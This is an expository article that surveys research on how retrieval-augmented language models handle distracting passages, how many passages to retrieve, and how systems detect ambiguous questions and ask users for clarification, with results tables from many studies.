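*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. The researchers tested 11 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, on 1,500 questions with between 5 and 100 passages from an ordinary search of Wikipedia. They measured how often an answer with retrieval was at least as good as one without it, how often a longer list of passages did at least as well as every shorter one, and how little the results depended on the order of the passages. Every model scored above 80% on all three measures. For most models, average accuracy generally rose with the number of passages, and the researchers advise adding passages until the input is full, if the budget allows.

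The first measure makes retrieval look safer than it is. Any question a model gets wrong closed-book counts as a success, because retrieval can't make the answer worse. If a model answers half the questions correctly closed-book, a score of 90% means retrieval spoiled one in five of its correct answers. Mistral Large lost its correct closed-book answer on about 14% of all questions and scored lower with retrieval than without.

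How far accuracy keeps rising as more passages are retrieved depends on the model. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The models had to find a fact in a text of about 128,000 tokens in one task, and decline to answer when the text did not contain the answer in another.

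| Passages supplied | Found the fact, open | Found the fact, commercial | Correctly declined, open | Correctly declined, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1% | 31.5% | 84.9% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| 25 | 71.3% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 67.9% | 80.3% | 61.2% | 52.7% |
| Whole text | 56.2% | 88.0% | 49.5% | 58.4% |

The open models did best with 25 passages, and the commercial models did best with the whole text. But as the number of passages grew, both groups became much worse at declining to answer questions that the collection couldn't answer. A builder who tests only on answerable questions won't notice this problem.

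The strongest models of 2026 show a similar split. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about charts, tables and page layouts in PDF files. The models received images of either the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, the top three pages from a search, or all the pages.

| Model | Evidence pages only | Top three pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
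| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost more points from evidence that a three-page search missed than from the distraction of reading every page. The same was narrowly true of GPT-5.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 12B lost more from distraction. Even Opus 5.5 scored 2.6 points lower with all the pages than with only the evidence. This gap probably understates the harm on long files, because a third of the questions are about single-page documents, where there is nothing extra to read. The software split files of more than eight pages into batches and combined the findings, so these results don't show how the models would handle a whole file in one prompt.

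### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the experiment guarantees that the evidence is in the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues put it in every prompt, as Cuconasu and colleagues did in their first experiment. Recall is then 100% from the start, so an added distractor can only do harm. Cao and colleagues used ordinary search results, where a longer list also finds more evidence. A model can therefore lose seven points to a hard distractor when the evidence is guaranteed and still gain from a longer list of search results.

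Jin and colleagues also used ordinary search results, so their disagreement with Cao and colleagues must have other causes. Three of their four models were small, while Cao and colleagues included several much larger ones. The retrievers also differed, and performance fell with e5 but often did not with BM25.

The content of the distractor also matters. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading passage that support the same wrong answer. One is true but concerns a different person, place or date from the one in the question, while the other makes a false claim about the one in the question. The study tested six open models on multiple-choice questions that each model could already answer without any passage. On its own, the true passage led models to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time and the false passage 75.4%. Adding evidence for the correct answer cut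 these rates to 0.9% and 21.0%.

An experiment with false passages will therefore show more harm than one based on Wikipedia, where most wrong answers come from accurate text about something else. The false passages misled models 38.1% of the time when they came before the evidence, but only 3.9% when they came after it.

The 0.9% figure doesn't apply to ambiguous questions. Wang and colleagues specified the person, place or date in each question, which gave the models a way to rule out the true passage. "What is the capital of Georgia?" doesn't specify whether Georgia is the country or the US state, so a model can't use the question to rule out a passage about either one.

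### What the remedies gain and cost

The remedy that needs the least computation is to keep k, the number of passages retrieved, small and fixed. Cuconasu and colleagues recommended three to five passages, but they based that advice on tests of models from 2023. Shim and colleagues compared several alternatives on the same fact-finding task with 128,000 tokens of text. Times are given in seconds per question.

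| Method | Open models | Time | Commercial models | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.1% | 1.5 | 61.7% | 4.7 |
| Top 5 with a reranker | 71.6% | 18.4 | 75.2% | 22.6 |
| Top 25 | 71.3% | 2.5 | 80.0% | 5.8 |
| Cut at the largest gap in scores | 47.7% | 8.6 | 64.4% | 6.5 |
| Learned selection (LDAR) | 77.3% | 3.9 | 90.5% | 8.0 |
| Whole text | 56.2% | 15.4 | 88.0% | 8.2 |

Reranking with a cut-off did much better than the plain top five. But supplying 25 passages worked about as well for the open models and better for the commercial ones, and took much less time. The choice of reranker also matters. When a different reranker, RankZephyr, picked five passages from the top 50, the open models scored 56.1%, lower than with the plain top five.

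A system can also choose k separately for each question. The simple rule in the table, which cuts the list where the similarity scores drop most, did badly. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) instead tested a classifier trained to predict from the question alone whether it needed two, three or four passages. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, 16.2% of answers were exactly correct with the classifier, compared with 17.7% when the system always used five passages. In a separate test with a dense retriever, even perfect predictions did worse than a fixed five, because some needed passages ranked below the cut. Accuracy rose to 19.9% only when a language model picked the predicted number of passages from a longer list, which adds another model call to each question.

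Shim and colleagues' method, LDAR, uses only the similarity scores, not the text. A small network learns which stretch of the ranked list to pass to the generator. It takes a narrow stretch when a few passages clearly outscore the rest and a wide one when none stands out. Its training signal is whether the generator answers correctly, so a builder needs questions with known answers and has to train it for each generator. LDAR used about a fifth of the text for the open models on this task and half for the commercial ones. Its advantage was smaller on benchmarks it had not trained on. On Natural Questions, the commercial models averaged 61.0% with LDAR and 59.0% with the whole text. Models were also worse at declining to answer with LDAR's longer lists than with five reranked passages.

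With compression, a system retrieves many passages and removes most of the text before passing the rest to the generator. AttnComp ranks 100 passages by how much attention they receive from the question in the middle layers of a language model, and keeps the top ones until they and the instruction account for 95% of the attention. It kept 7.5 passages on average for HotpotQA and 3.7 for PopQA, and it can drop them all if none seems relevant. Across five datasets, average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 44.2% with one seventeenth of the text, and the time per question fell from 2.18 to 1.07 seconds. Four other compression methods lowered accuracy by about three to six points, and one of them took 41 seconds per question. AttnComp needs training, and it will probably keep rival passages, since they attract attention too.

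Instead of removing distractors, a builder can train the generator to resist them. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. In one version the passages were ordinary search results. In the other they were the most distracting ones available, accompanied by an evidence passage in half of the examples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on other questions from Natural Questions:

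| Training | All questions | Evidence present | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 56.7% | 12.8% |
| Ordinary search results | 46.9% | 62.4% | 21.0% |
| Hard distractors | 49.4% | 59.8% | 32.0% |

Training with hard distractors gave the best overall result, but it beat training on ordinary search results only on questions with no evidence in the prompt. On those questions the model had learned to ignore the passages and answer from memory, so its extra correct answers have no retrieved source. For a product that has to cite its sources, training on ordinary search results may be better, since that model did best when the evidence was present.

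## What goes wrong when the question is ambiguous

Choosing how many passages to supply is a tradeoff, because an added passage may be useful evidence or a distractor. When a question is ambiguous, the same passage can be either, depending on what the user meant.

Ambiguous questions are common. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify the questions in several widely used test sets. Depending on the set, it marked between 16% and over 50% as underspecified, meaning that a reader can't settle on one interpretation without more context. The question in the paper's title, for example, doesn't specify the championship or the year. Models did significantly worse on underspecified questions. Rewriting them to be specific, while keeping the reference answers the same, raised accuracy.

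Retrieval also helps less with ambiguous questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions that lists the separate readings of each ambiguous question. The sample included 575 ambiguous questions, with an average of 4.3 readings each. Some contained a name that several people share. Others left out a date, place or version. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Giving the models Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions, but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones.

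### The retriever returns mostly one reading

A dense retriever computes the same vector for "What is the capital of Georgia?" whether the user means the country or the US state, so it ranks passages the same way in both cases.

One reading can fill the top of that ranking just because the collection contains more text about it. Suppose a collection has 200 passages that fit one reading and 5 that fit another, and the scores favour neither reading. The top five results would include at least one passage on the second reading only about 12% of the time, and the top 20 would about 40% of the time.

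Real retrievers also favour famous subjects, even when the question makes clear that the user means someone else. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* with a benchmark called AmbER, for which they collected names shared by several people or things and wrote questions that fit only one of them. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" is about a trombonist, not the president. One retriever, BLINK, ranked the president's article first, the article on his assassin, John Wilkes Booth, second, and the musician's sixth.

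The table shows how often four retrievers ranked the right article first for questions about people. BLINK and Bootleg are entity linkers, which are designed to identify who or what a name refers to.

| Retriever | Most popular person with the name | Less popular namesakes |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word overlap) | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| DPR (dense) | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% |

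DPR, the retriever developed by Karpukhin and colleagues, ranked a namesake's article above the right one for 27.0% of questions about the less popular people, but for only 2.6% of questions about the most popular ones. In a test with seven human participants, they picked the right article out of three every time for questions about people.

Chen and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, not by how much text the collection held on each person, so AmbER doesn't directly show that retrievers favour the best-covered reading. But TF-IDF also favoured popular people, even though it only counts words and has no learned information about who is famous. The researchers suggest that popular people have longer articles, which would make coverage part of the cause.

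These retrievers are old, and a newer one might use the word "instrument" better, but a truly ambiguous question contains no such clue. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to build *AmbigDocs*, a set of 36,000 questions about names shared by at least two people, places or things. Each question comes with one evidence passage for every namesake that has an answer, about 2.9 on average. When a dense retriever searched Wikipedia with these questions, its top five results contained only 1.2 of the evidence passages on average. Other retrieved passages may have contained some of the answers, so the true coverage was probably a little better.

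### The generator answers for one reading without saying so

To test generators separately from retrievers, Lee and colleagues put the evidence passages for all the namesakes into the prompt, up to five. One question was "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. A complete answer gives both periods, each with the senator's full name.

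| Model | Complete | Some namesakes, with full names | One answer, no full name | Merged | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 25% | 12% | 21% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 42% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27% | 32% | 15% | 21% | 5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 13% | 34% | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 47% | 19% | 20% | 7% |

Mistral-7B answered that Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838. GPT-3.5 gave the same dates for "Senator Grundy". Both left out Joseph Grundy, but GPT-3.5's answer is worse because it gives no first name, so a user who meant Joseph can't tell that the dates are for someone else.

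Models often leave out a reading that they could have answered. *AmbigDocs* tested models from 2023, but *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that turn questions into database queries, a task that involves no passages or search. On ambiguous questions where a model could answer every reading when asked about each one separately, it returned all of them only 12% to 28% of the time.

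The models that Su and Cardie tested rarely asked clarifying questions. Without retrieved passages, they did so in at most 4.9% of their responses to ambiguous questions, and most did so even less often with passages. Su and Cardie had prompted the models to answer the question, which probably kept these rates low.

Retrieval had a similar effect on models that could decide whether to search. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) paired underspecified questions, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", with specific versions, such as "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" They counted a response to an underspecified question as correct if the model didn't give a definite answer, for instance if it asked for clarification. On average, nine models did this 27.7% of the time without a search tool and 22.0% of the time with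 one, and seven of the nine did worse with the tool. Search did help with the specific versions, raising accuracy from 73.8% to 80.6%.

A likely reason is that each passage the search returns looks like an answer. For example, a passage that describes Atlanta as the capital of Georgia doesn't indicate that the question could also be about the country.

### The generator merges namesakes

Llama-2-7B treated the two senators as one man. It answered that Senator Grundy served from December 1929 to December 1930 "and again from October 19, 1829, to July 4, 1838", which puts his second term a century before his first. The model made this mistake even though, unlike the 2020 system, it had read both passages together in its prompt, and each passage gave the senator's full name.

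About a fifth of each model's answers in the table count as merged. The category is broader than the Grundy example suggests and also includes answers like "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio." There are three Judge Days, and each birthplace is right for one of them. The sentence is misleading mainly because it presents them as one person.

Similar names can lead a model to treat two people as one, even when the rest of the text distinguishes them. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model could tell if two descriptions from the history of the Mongol world concerned the same person. The model was right 94.4% of the time with the names removed and 88.0% with them restored. In all 13 errors it made with the names restored, it treated two different people as one, and it had judged ten of those pairs correctly without the names. Many of the names were different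 spellings or transliterations, so the task differs from answering from retrieved passages, but the result suggests that a model can give similar names more weight than the facts.

### The generator refuses because sources seem to conflict

A generator might also treat two accurate passages as contradictory. If one names Atlanta as the capital of Georgia and another names Tbilisi, a cautious model may reply that the sources disagree, even though one is about the US state and the other is about the country.

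Instructions can encourage a RAG system to refuse ambiguous questions. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) had a language model rewrite reference answers from retrieved evidence, with instructions to output "Evidence inconclusive" if the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. That rule is sensible when two sources disagree about one fact, but a RAG system that followed it would probably refuse many ambiguous questions for which it had found every answer.

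Without such a rule, refusals seem to be rare. In *AmbigDocs*, at most 8% of any model's responses contained no correct answer, and some of those were wrong answers, not refusals. In Su and Cardie's tests, no model refused more than 2% of the ambiguous questions.

The content of the retrieved passages can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none, for example by expressing uncertainty or contradicting something. Six models declined to answer 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them suggested there was none. These figures cover questions about future events and questions with false assumptions as well as ambiguous ones. Passages about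 Atlanta or Tbilisi would mostly fall into the first group, because each one states an answer.

### Error rates on clear and ambiguous questions

*MRAG-Suite* is a benchmark for RAG systems that retrieve images and scanned pages as well as text. Ji compared 200 ambiguous questions with 200 clear ones. Exact-match accuracy was 17.6% on the ambiguous questions and 23.5% on the clear ones. The hallucination rate, defined here as the share of claims that the retrieved evidence neither supported nor contradicted, was 58.7% on the ambiguous questions and 49.2% on the clear ones. Two kinds of error stood out on the ambiguous questions. Some answers covered only one reading, and others merged evidence for several readings into claims that no source supported.

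The comparison is fairly weak. Each group has 200 questions, so the 5.9-point difference is about 12 questions and could be due to chance. Ji describes the clear questions as a matched set in one place and as random in another, so they may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

A study can avoid that problem by removing information from a question and comparing the answers before and after. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this with deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. The study first examined 203 cases in which researchers had asked an agent a question and later reworded it. In 176 of them, the final wording added information, most often a limit such as a period or place, or a precise technical term. The study then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks.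 For example, it changed "non-aspirin NSAIDs" to "pain relievers".

Three agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4, answered both versions of each question, and a model graded each answer against the original question. Removing a limit or a technical term from the question significantly lowered scores in most tests, but the documents the agents cited supported their claims about as often as before.

That need not contradict the rise in hallucination in *MRAG-Suite*, because Wen and colleagues checked only claims that came with a citation, while Ji checked every claim in the answer. The agents may have written accurate, well-sourced reports about something the user had not asked for. A citation check would pass such a report because it compares the answer with its sources, not with what the user meant.

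These agents did search more broadly when the question was vague. With the least specific questions, a larger share of the documents they retrieved at each step was new. They did not use this material more, however. For two of the three agents, the proportion of new search terms that came from earlier results fell. (Most of these questions were open-ended, and a vague question doesn't always have conflicting answers, so the results apply only partly to ambiguous questions as defined here.)

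### Why a wider search can make things worse

If a search returns results for only one reading of a question, an obvious remedy is to search for the other readings too. Query expansion rewrites the question, or adds words to it, before the search. In one version, a model rewrites the question in several ways, and the system searches for each rewrite and pools the results.

For "Who played Annie?", the system might write one query each for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. If each query retrieves five passages, the generator receives 15, and for a user who means the 2014 version, ten of them are about the other two versions. All 15 are likely to contain the name Annie and discuss who played her, so a reranker has no good basis for removing those ten. If each query retrieved fifty passages instead, two thirds would still be about the other two versions.

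A single search might have returned five passages about one version. There would be no competing passages if the user meant that version, but no evidence for the answer if the user meant another.

Whether the wider search helps depends on how the generator answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people asking the question mean the 2014 version, 30% the 1982 version and 10% the 1999 version. The table also assumes that the generator reads every passage perfectly.

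| What the system does | Users who get the answer they wanted |
|---|---|
| Finds only the 2014 version and answers for it | 60% |
| Finds only the 1982 version and answers for it | 30% |
| Finds all three and answers for the 2014 version | 60% |
| Finds all three and picks one at random | 33% |
| Finds all three and gives each answer with its year | 100% |

A system that gives one answer can't satisfy more than 60% of users, however widely it searches. A wider search guards against finding only a less common reading, but it also gives the generator two more ways to choose wrongly.

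This assumes that expansion finds the other readings, but it often doesn't. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025), Abe, Takeoka and colleagues tested three methods, in which a model added keywords to the question, added a made-up passage answering it, or reworded it. The table shows results for *AmbigDocs* questions with at least four readings. The second column gives recall within the top 100 results, and the columns after it give the change in percentage points.

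| Retriever | No expansion | Keywords added | Made-up passage added | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 60.0% | −0.5 | 0.0 | +3.6 |
| Contriever (dense) | 72.8% | −19.2 | −25.5 | −18.3 |
| E5 (dense) | 70.1% | −34.1 | −31.4 | −37.6 |

Expansion also lowered the dense retrievers' recall on questions with two or three readings, though by less, so ambiguity was only part of the problem. On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, expansion raised BM25's recall by 7 to 13 points. Fewer of those questions involve namesakes, and Abe and colleagues suggest that the documents relevant to each question's different readings are more alike.

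When each reading was evaluated separately, expansion generally helped or did no harm for the most popular readings, and became less effective for rarer ones. Models have more information about popular subjects, so the words they add tend to describe the popular readings. Rewording the question for BM25 was the only method that helped at every level of popularity.

The study used small or older models and tested one expansion at a time. Using several rewrites that each name a different reading of the question would probably cover more readings, but pooling rewrites that all lean towards the popular reading would mostly add more text about that reading.

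### From invented rivals to real questions

The claim that those ten extra passages would lower accuracy is partly an inference. The clearest evidence that competing passages lower accuracy is Liu's experiment with invented secret codes, in which a second code under the same name sharply reduced the probability of the right one. Real passages contain details that an invented code lacks, such as the year of a film, and a generator could use them to distinguish the readings. But it can't use them to choose the reading the user meant, because the question doesn't mention the year.

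*AmbigDocs* partly tests this with more natural text. The table shows how much of the reference answers the models' responses contained, on average, for each set of passages in the prompt.

| Model | One namesake's evidence | All namesakes' evidence | All evidence plus search results | Top five search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.5% | 63.2% | 50.9% | 41.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.2% | 56.1% | 48.3% | 38.4% |
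| Llama-2-7B | 78.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 76.8% | 44.1% | 38.3% | 30.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 39.3% | 33.7% | 29.4% |

The drop from the first column to the second is weaker evidence of harm from rival passages than it looks, because the task also changed. When given several passages, the model had to report all the answers instead of just one, so a model that read perfectly but stopped after the first answer would also score lower.

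The third column gives a cleaner comparison. Lee and colleagues kept the same evidence and added high-ranking search results until there were five passages, and every model scored 4 to 12 points lower. The added passages came from a search for the ambiguous question, but some were probably ordinary distractors rather than rivals.

Su and Cardie also tested 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each limited to one reading. Retrieved passages raised the ten models' average accuracy on these rewrites from about 43% to 47%, compared with a gain of 13 points on questions that were clear from the start. The passages seem to have been retrieved for the original ambiguous questions, so many would have concerned other readings. They may also have lacked evidence for rarer readings, which would explain a small gain. At least some of the text did harm, since passages slightly lowered accuracy for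 three of the models, including GPT-4.

The *MisleadQA* results are more encouraging. They suggest that rivals may do much less damage once a system learns which reading the user wants and states it in the question.

None of these studies compared a narrow search with a wide one on the same ambiguous questions while keeping the user's intended reading fixed. Such a test would show directly how much harm the extra readings do when the system must give one answer.

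### When the user should see every reading

If the system is meant to report all the answers, each of the 15 passages about *Annie* supports part of the answer. Searching too narrowly is then the more serious mistake.

The last two columns of the *AmbigDocs* table compare two conditions with five passages each. One guaranteed the evidence for every namesake, and the other relied on the search. Every model reported less with the search results alone, by 4 to 13 points. Three of the five models lost more from missing evidence than they had from the added passages, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lost slightly more from the added passages.

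Better retrieval coverage only helps if the generator includes the retrieved information in its answer. GPT-4 gave a complete answer to only 39% of the questions, even when its prompt contained the evidence for all the namesakes and nothing else. Widening the search without changing how the system answers may produce more merged or arbitrary answers, even if recall improves.

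## Detecting an ambiguous question and asking the user

A wider search can find passages for every reading of a question, but only the user can say which reading they meant. The system can often find out by asking, in one short exchange. It shouldn't ask about every question, so it needs a way to recognise the ambiguous ones. Researchers disagree about which questions are ambiguous.

### What counts as ambiguous

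*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they reworded the question slightly to fit each answer. For the development and test questions, two people did this separately and a third checked their work. More than half of these questions had more than one answer.

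Most of the ambiguous questions seem to have only one answer. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out might mean the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the cinema release on 16 November, and might not know that the two dates differ. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, 39% had an unclear event, such as the wedding of a television couple who had both an informal and a legal one, and 23% had an unclear person or thing, such as Clay Matthews, the name of two American football players.

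A question can have several answers that don't conflict. AmbigQA marks "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because its answers include a mountain peak, a state and a country, although the tree stands in all three. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee and colleagues relabelled 1,679 AmbigQA questions using a stricter definition, which requires the answers to conflict. They changed 206 questions from ambiguous to unambiguous, about a third of those AmbigQA had marked as ambiguous in the sample, and changed 15 the other way.

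*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) makes the same objection. AmbigQA lists both Benito Mussolini and the Fascists as answers to the question of who took control of the Italian government in 1922. A current model would normally mention both in one sentence, so it has nothing to ask the user.

The stricter labels leave out some common cases that a working system will receive. Lee and colleagues dropped 321 of their original 2,000 AmbigQA questions because the answers change over time. They also excluded questions whose answers depend on who is asking, such as "What's my IP address?"

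### Why varied answers are a poor signal

A common way to detect ambiguity is to have a model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. One measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p · log<sub>2</sub> p,

where p is the share of the samples that gave a particular answer. Entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same and rises as they spread out. The samples in this table are invented.

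| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Georgia, model A | Atlanta 5, Tbilisi 5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Capital of Georgia, model B | Atlanta 10 | 0.0 | Yes |
| Location of the Colosseum | Rome 5, Italy 3, Europe 2 | 1.5 | No |
| Birth year of an obscure poet | 10 different years | 3.3 | No |

Both unambiguous questions have higher entropy than the ambiguous one, so no cut-off can separate them. The poet has only one birth year, and the answers vary because the model is guessing. The opposite error occurs with Model B, which never produces Tbilisi, so its answers agree and the ambiguous question looks clear. Confusing ignorance with ambiguity is especially troublesome for RAG, because builders often use retrieval for the rare facts that models have to guess.

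Some researchers count a model's ignorance as a kind of ambiguity. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,000 queries in eight categories. Most of the categories concern the query itself, such as a phrase with two meanings ("Tell me about the source of Nile", where Source of the Nile is also a board game) or a missing time or place. But one category covers queries about things unfamiliar to the model. Under that definition, a clear question about a new product is ambiguous for any model whose training data doesn't cover the product.

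Another option is to ask a model directly whether a question is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples and step-by-step reasoning improved the judgements of 2023 models only slightly. Su and Cardie tested ten somewhat newer models, and most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions but often called clear ones ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of clear questions and at most 27% of ambiguous ones. Adding retrieved passages mainly made models more likely to call a question clear, even though the passages could have revealed a second reading.

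### Looking for contradictions between answers

ARCHIVE, the detector that Lee and colleagues built, checks whether a question's possible answers contradict each other. It works in four steps.

1. **Early exit.** A small classifier looks for questions that are visibly incomplete, such as "what is the" or "who sings this". It labels them ambiguous at once, without running a large language model.
2. **Candidate answers.** For the remaining questions, a language model receives five requests to list possible answers as short statements. The system keeps up to ten of the most frequent ones. If there are fewer than ten, it repeats some to fill the list.
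3. **Contradiction grid.** Another small model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The results form a grid of ten rows and ten columns.
4. **Classification.** A final classifier reads the grid and the question's vector. It decides whether the question is ambiguous, has one definite answer, or is open-ended, like "How should I organize my desk?", where answers differ without conflicting.

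Suppose five of the ten answers name Atlanta and five name Tbilisi. Each Atlanta answer contradicts each Tbilisi answer, so 25 of the 45 pairs conflict. If nine answers agree and one is made up, only nine pairs conflict, all in the row and column of the made-up answer. Lee and colleagues trained the classifier to ignore this second pattern by planting false answers and penalising changes in its prediction.

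This protects against a single invented answer but probably not against a model that guesses every time. If it guessed ten different birth years for the poet, all 45 pairs would contradict each other. Giving the model retrieved passages in the second step should help, since it can then take its answers from them.

To test ARCHIVE, Lee and colleagues assembled QUIREQA, a benchmark of 4,703 questions from four sources, including real search queries. They report F1, a score that is high only when a method finds most of the questions in a class and rarely wrongly includes others. The table gives F1 on 218 factual questions, first for the ambiguous ones and then for the unambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B generated the answers.

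| Method | No passages | Three retrieved passages | Correct passages supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHIVE | 61 / 86 | 77 / 81 | 77 / 88 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 45 / 70 | 62 / 83 | 61 / 84 |
| Entropy of answers | 50 / 2 | 50 / 17 | 65 / 7 |

The entropy method classified almost every question as ambiguous. Retrieved passages made ARCHIVE much better at finding ambiguous questions but slightly worse on unambiguous ones, probably because distractors suggested wrong answers that contradicted the right one.

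On the whole benchmark, ARCHIVE scored 89 and 90, only about two points above the step-by-step prompt, but it took 0.13 seconds per question instead of 2.13. These totals make the task look easier than it is, because about a third of QUIREQA's questions are visibly malformed. ARCHIVE detected those almost perfectly, but its F1 on well-formed ambiguous questions was only 66. It had also trained on other questions from the benchmark, an advantage the prompt lacked. On a separate set of trivia questions that GPT-4o had made vague, ARCHIVE still came first, with 79 and 69.

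### Questions that become ambiguous after the search

A system can detect some ambiguous questions from the conversation alone, such as when a user asks about the rewards of "this credit card" after the assistant has just described two. Other questions seem clear until the system searches. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken. The wording implies there is only one such language, but the retrieved passages describe Welsh, Breton and Cornish. Similarly, an employee who asks about "the parental leave policy" may not know that the company has a different one in each country.

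A system can check for ambiguity both before and after retrieval. The first check can avoid a pointless search, and the second can catch questions that only the collection shows to be ambiguous. He et al. at IBM trained one small model to do both. Their dataset, ClariEdge, has 3,892 examples, most of them conversations with several turns. The last question is ambiguous in 1,071 examples and plainly clear in 2,000.

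The other 821 are "hard negatives", questions that look ambiguous but aren't. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has already mentioned working in the Northeast division. "Which one has the best battery life?" is also clear after a discussion of several phones, because it asks for a comparison of all of them.

The researchers fine-tuned Granite-4.1-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, and compared it with larger models that received only written instructions. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model classified correctly.

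| Model | Ambiguous | Plainly clear | Hard negatives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.8 | 83.0 | 65.8 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 73.1 |
| Granite-4.1-3B, instructions only | 26.9 | 88.0 | 55.7 | 64.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol detected slightly more of the ambiguous questions than the fine-tuned model, but it also called for clarification on more than a quarter of the clear ones. GPT-4o rarely asked for clarification unnecessarily, but it missed half of the ambiguous questions.

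When the researchers removed hard negatives from the training data of a similar model, its accuracy on the hard negatives in the test fell from 87.3% to 35.4%. It detected more of the ambiguous questions (97.1%, up from 84.6%) because it had become more likely to ask for clarification on any question.

The comparison favours the fine-tuned model in two ways. It learned from examples produced by the same process as the test. Many of the hard negatives also began as questions that another language model wrote to be ambiguous but human reviewers judged clear, so they were likely to mislead models without special training. The skill seems to carry over to new subjects, since the similar model scored 92.6% in banking and 90.2% in telecommunications, neither of which was in the training data. But those questions came from much the same process, so a builder would still need to test the model on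 real users' questions.

Accuracy was 93.0% when the check ran before retrieval and 100% when it ran after. The later check was easier because that part of the test had no hard negatives. It can also detect only the readings that the retriever has found, a limit that the score doesn't reflect. If all five passages about the capital of Georgia concern Atlanta, the question will look clear. For some of the ClariEdge examples, the researchers expanded the query to collect passages on readings that an ordinary search might have missed.

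### What to ask

The number of possible readings determines the form of the clarifying question in ClariEdge.

- With two or three options, the system gives a short answer for each and asks which one the user meant. For the Brittonic question, it explains that Welsh and Breton are still spoken and that Cornish died out but has since been revived.
- With four to eight options, it lists them without answers. If someone asks how "the fast food chain" grew in the United States, it names chains such as Jack in the Box and Chipotle.
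- With more than eight, or when it can't list them, it asks an open question, such as "Which American poet are you referring to?"

The first form often saves the user from having to reply, because the answer is already there. A list is only useful if it includes the reading the user meant, however. After retrieval, GPT-5.6 Sol's clarifying questions included on average 64% of the options in the reference questions, compared with 91% for the fine-tuned model. (Each figure covers only the ambiguous questions that the model had recognised.)

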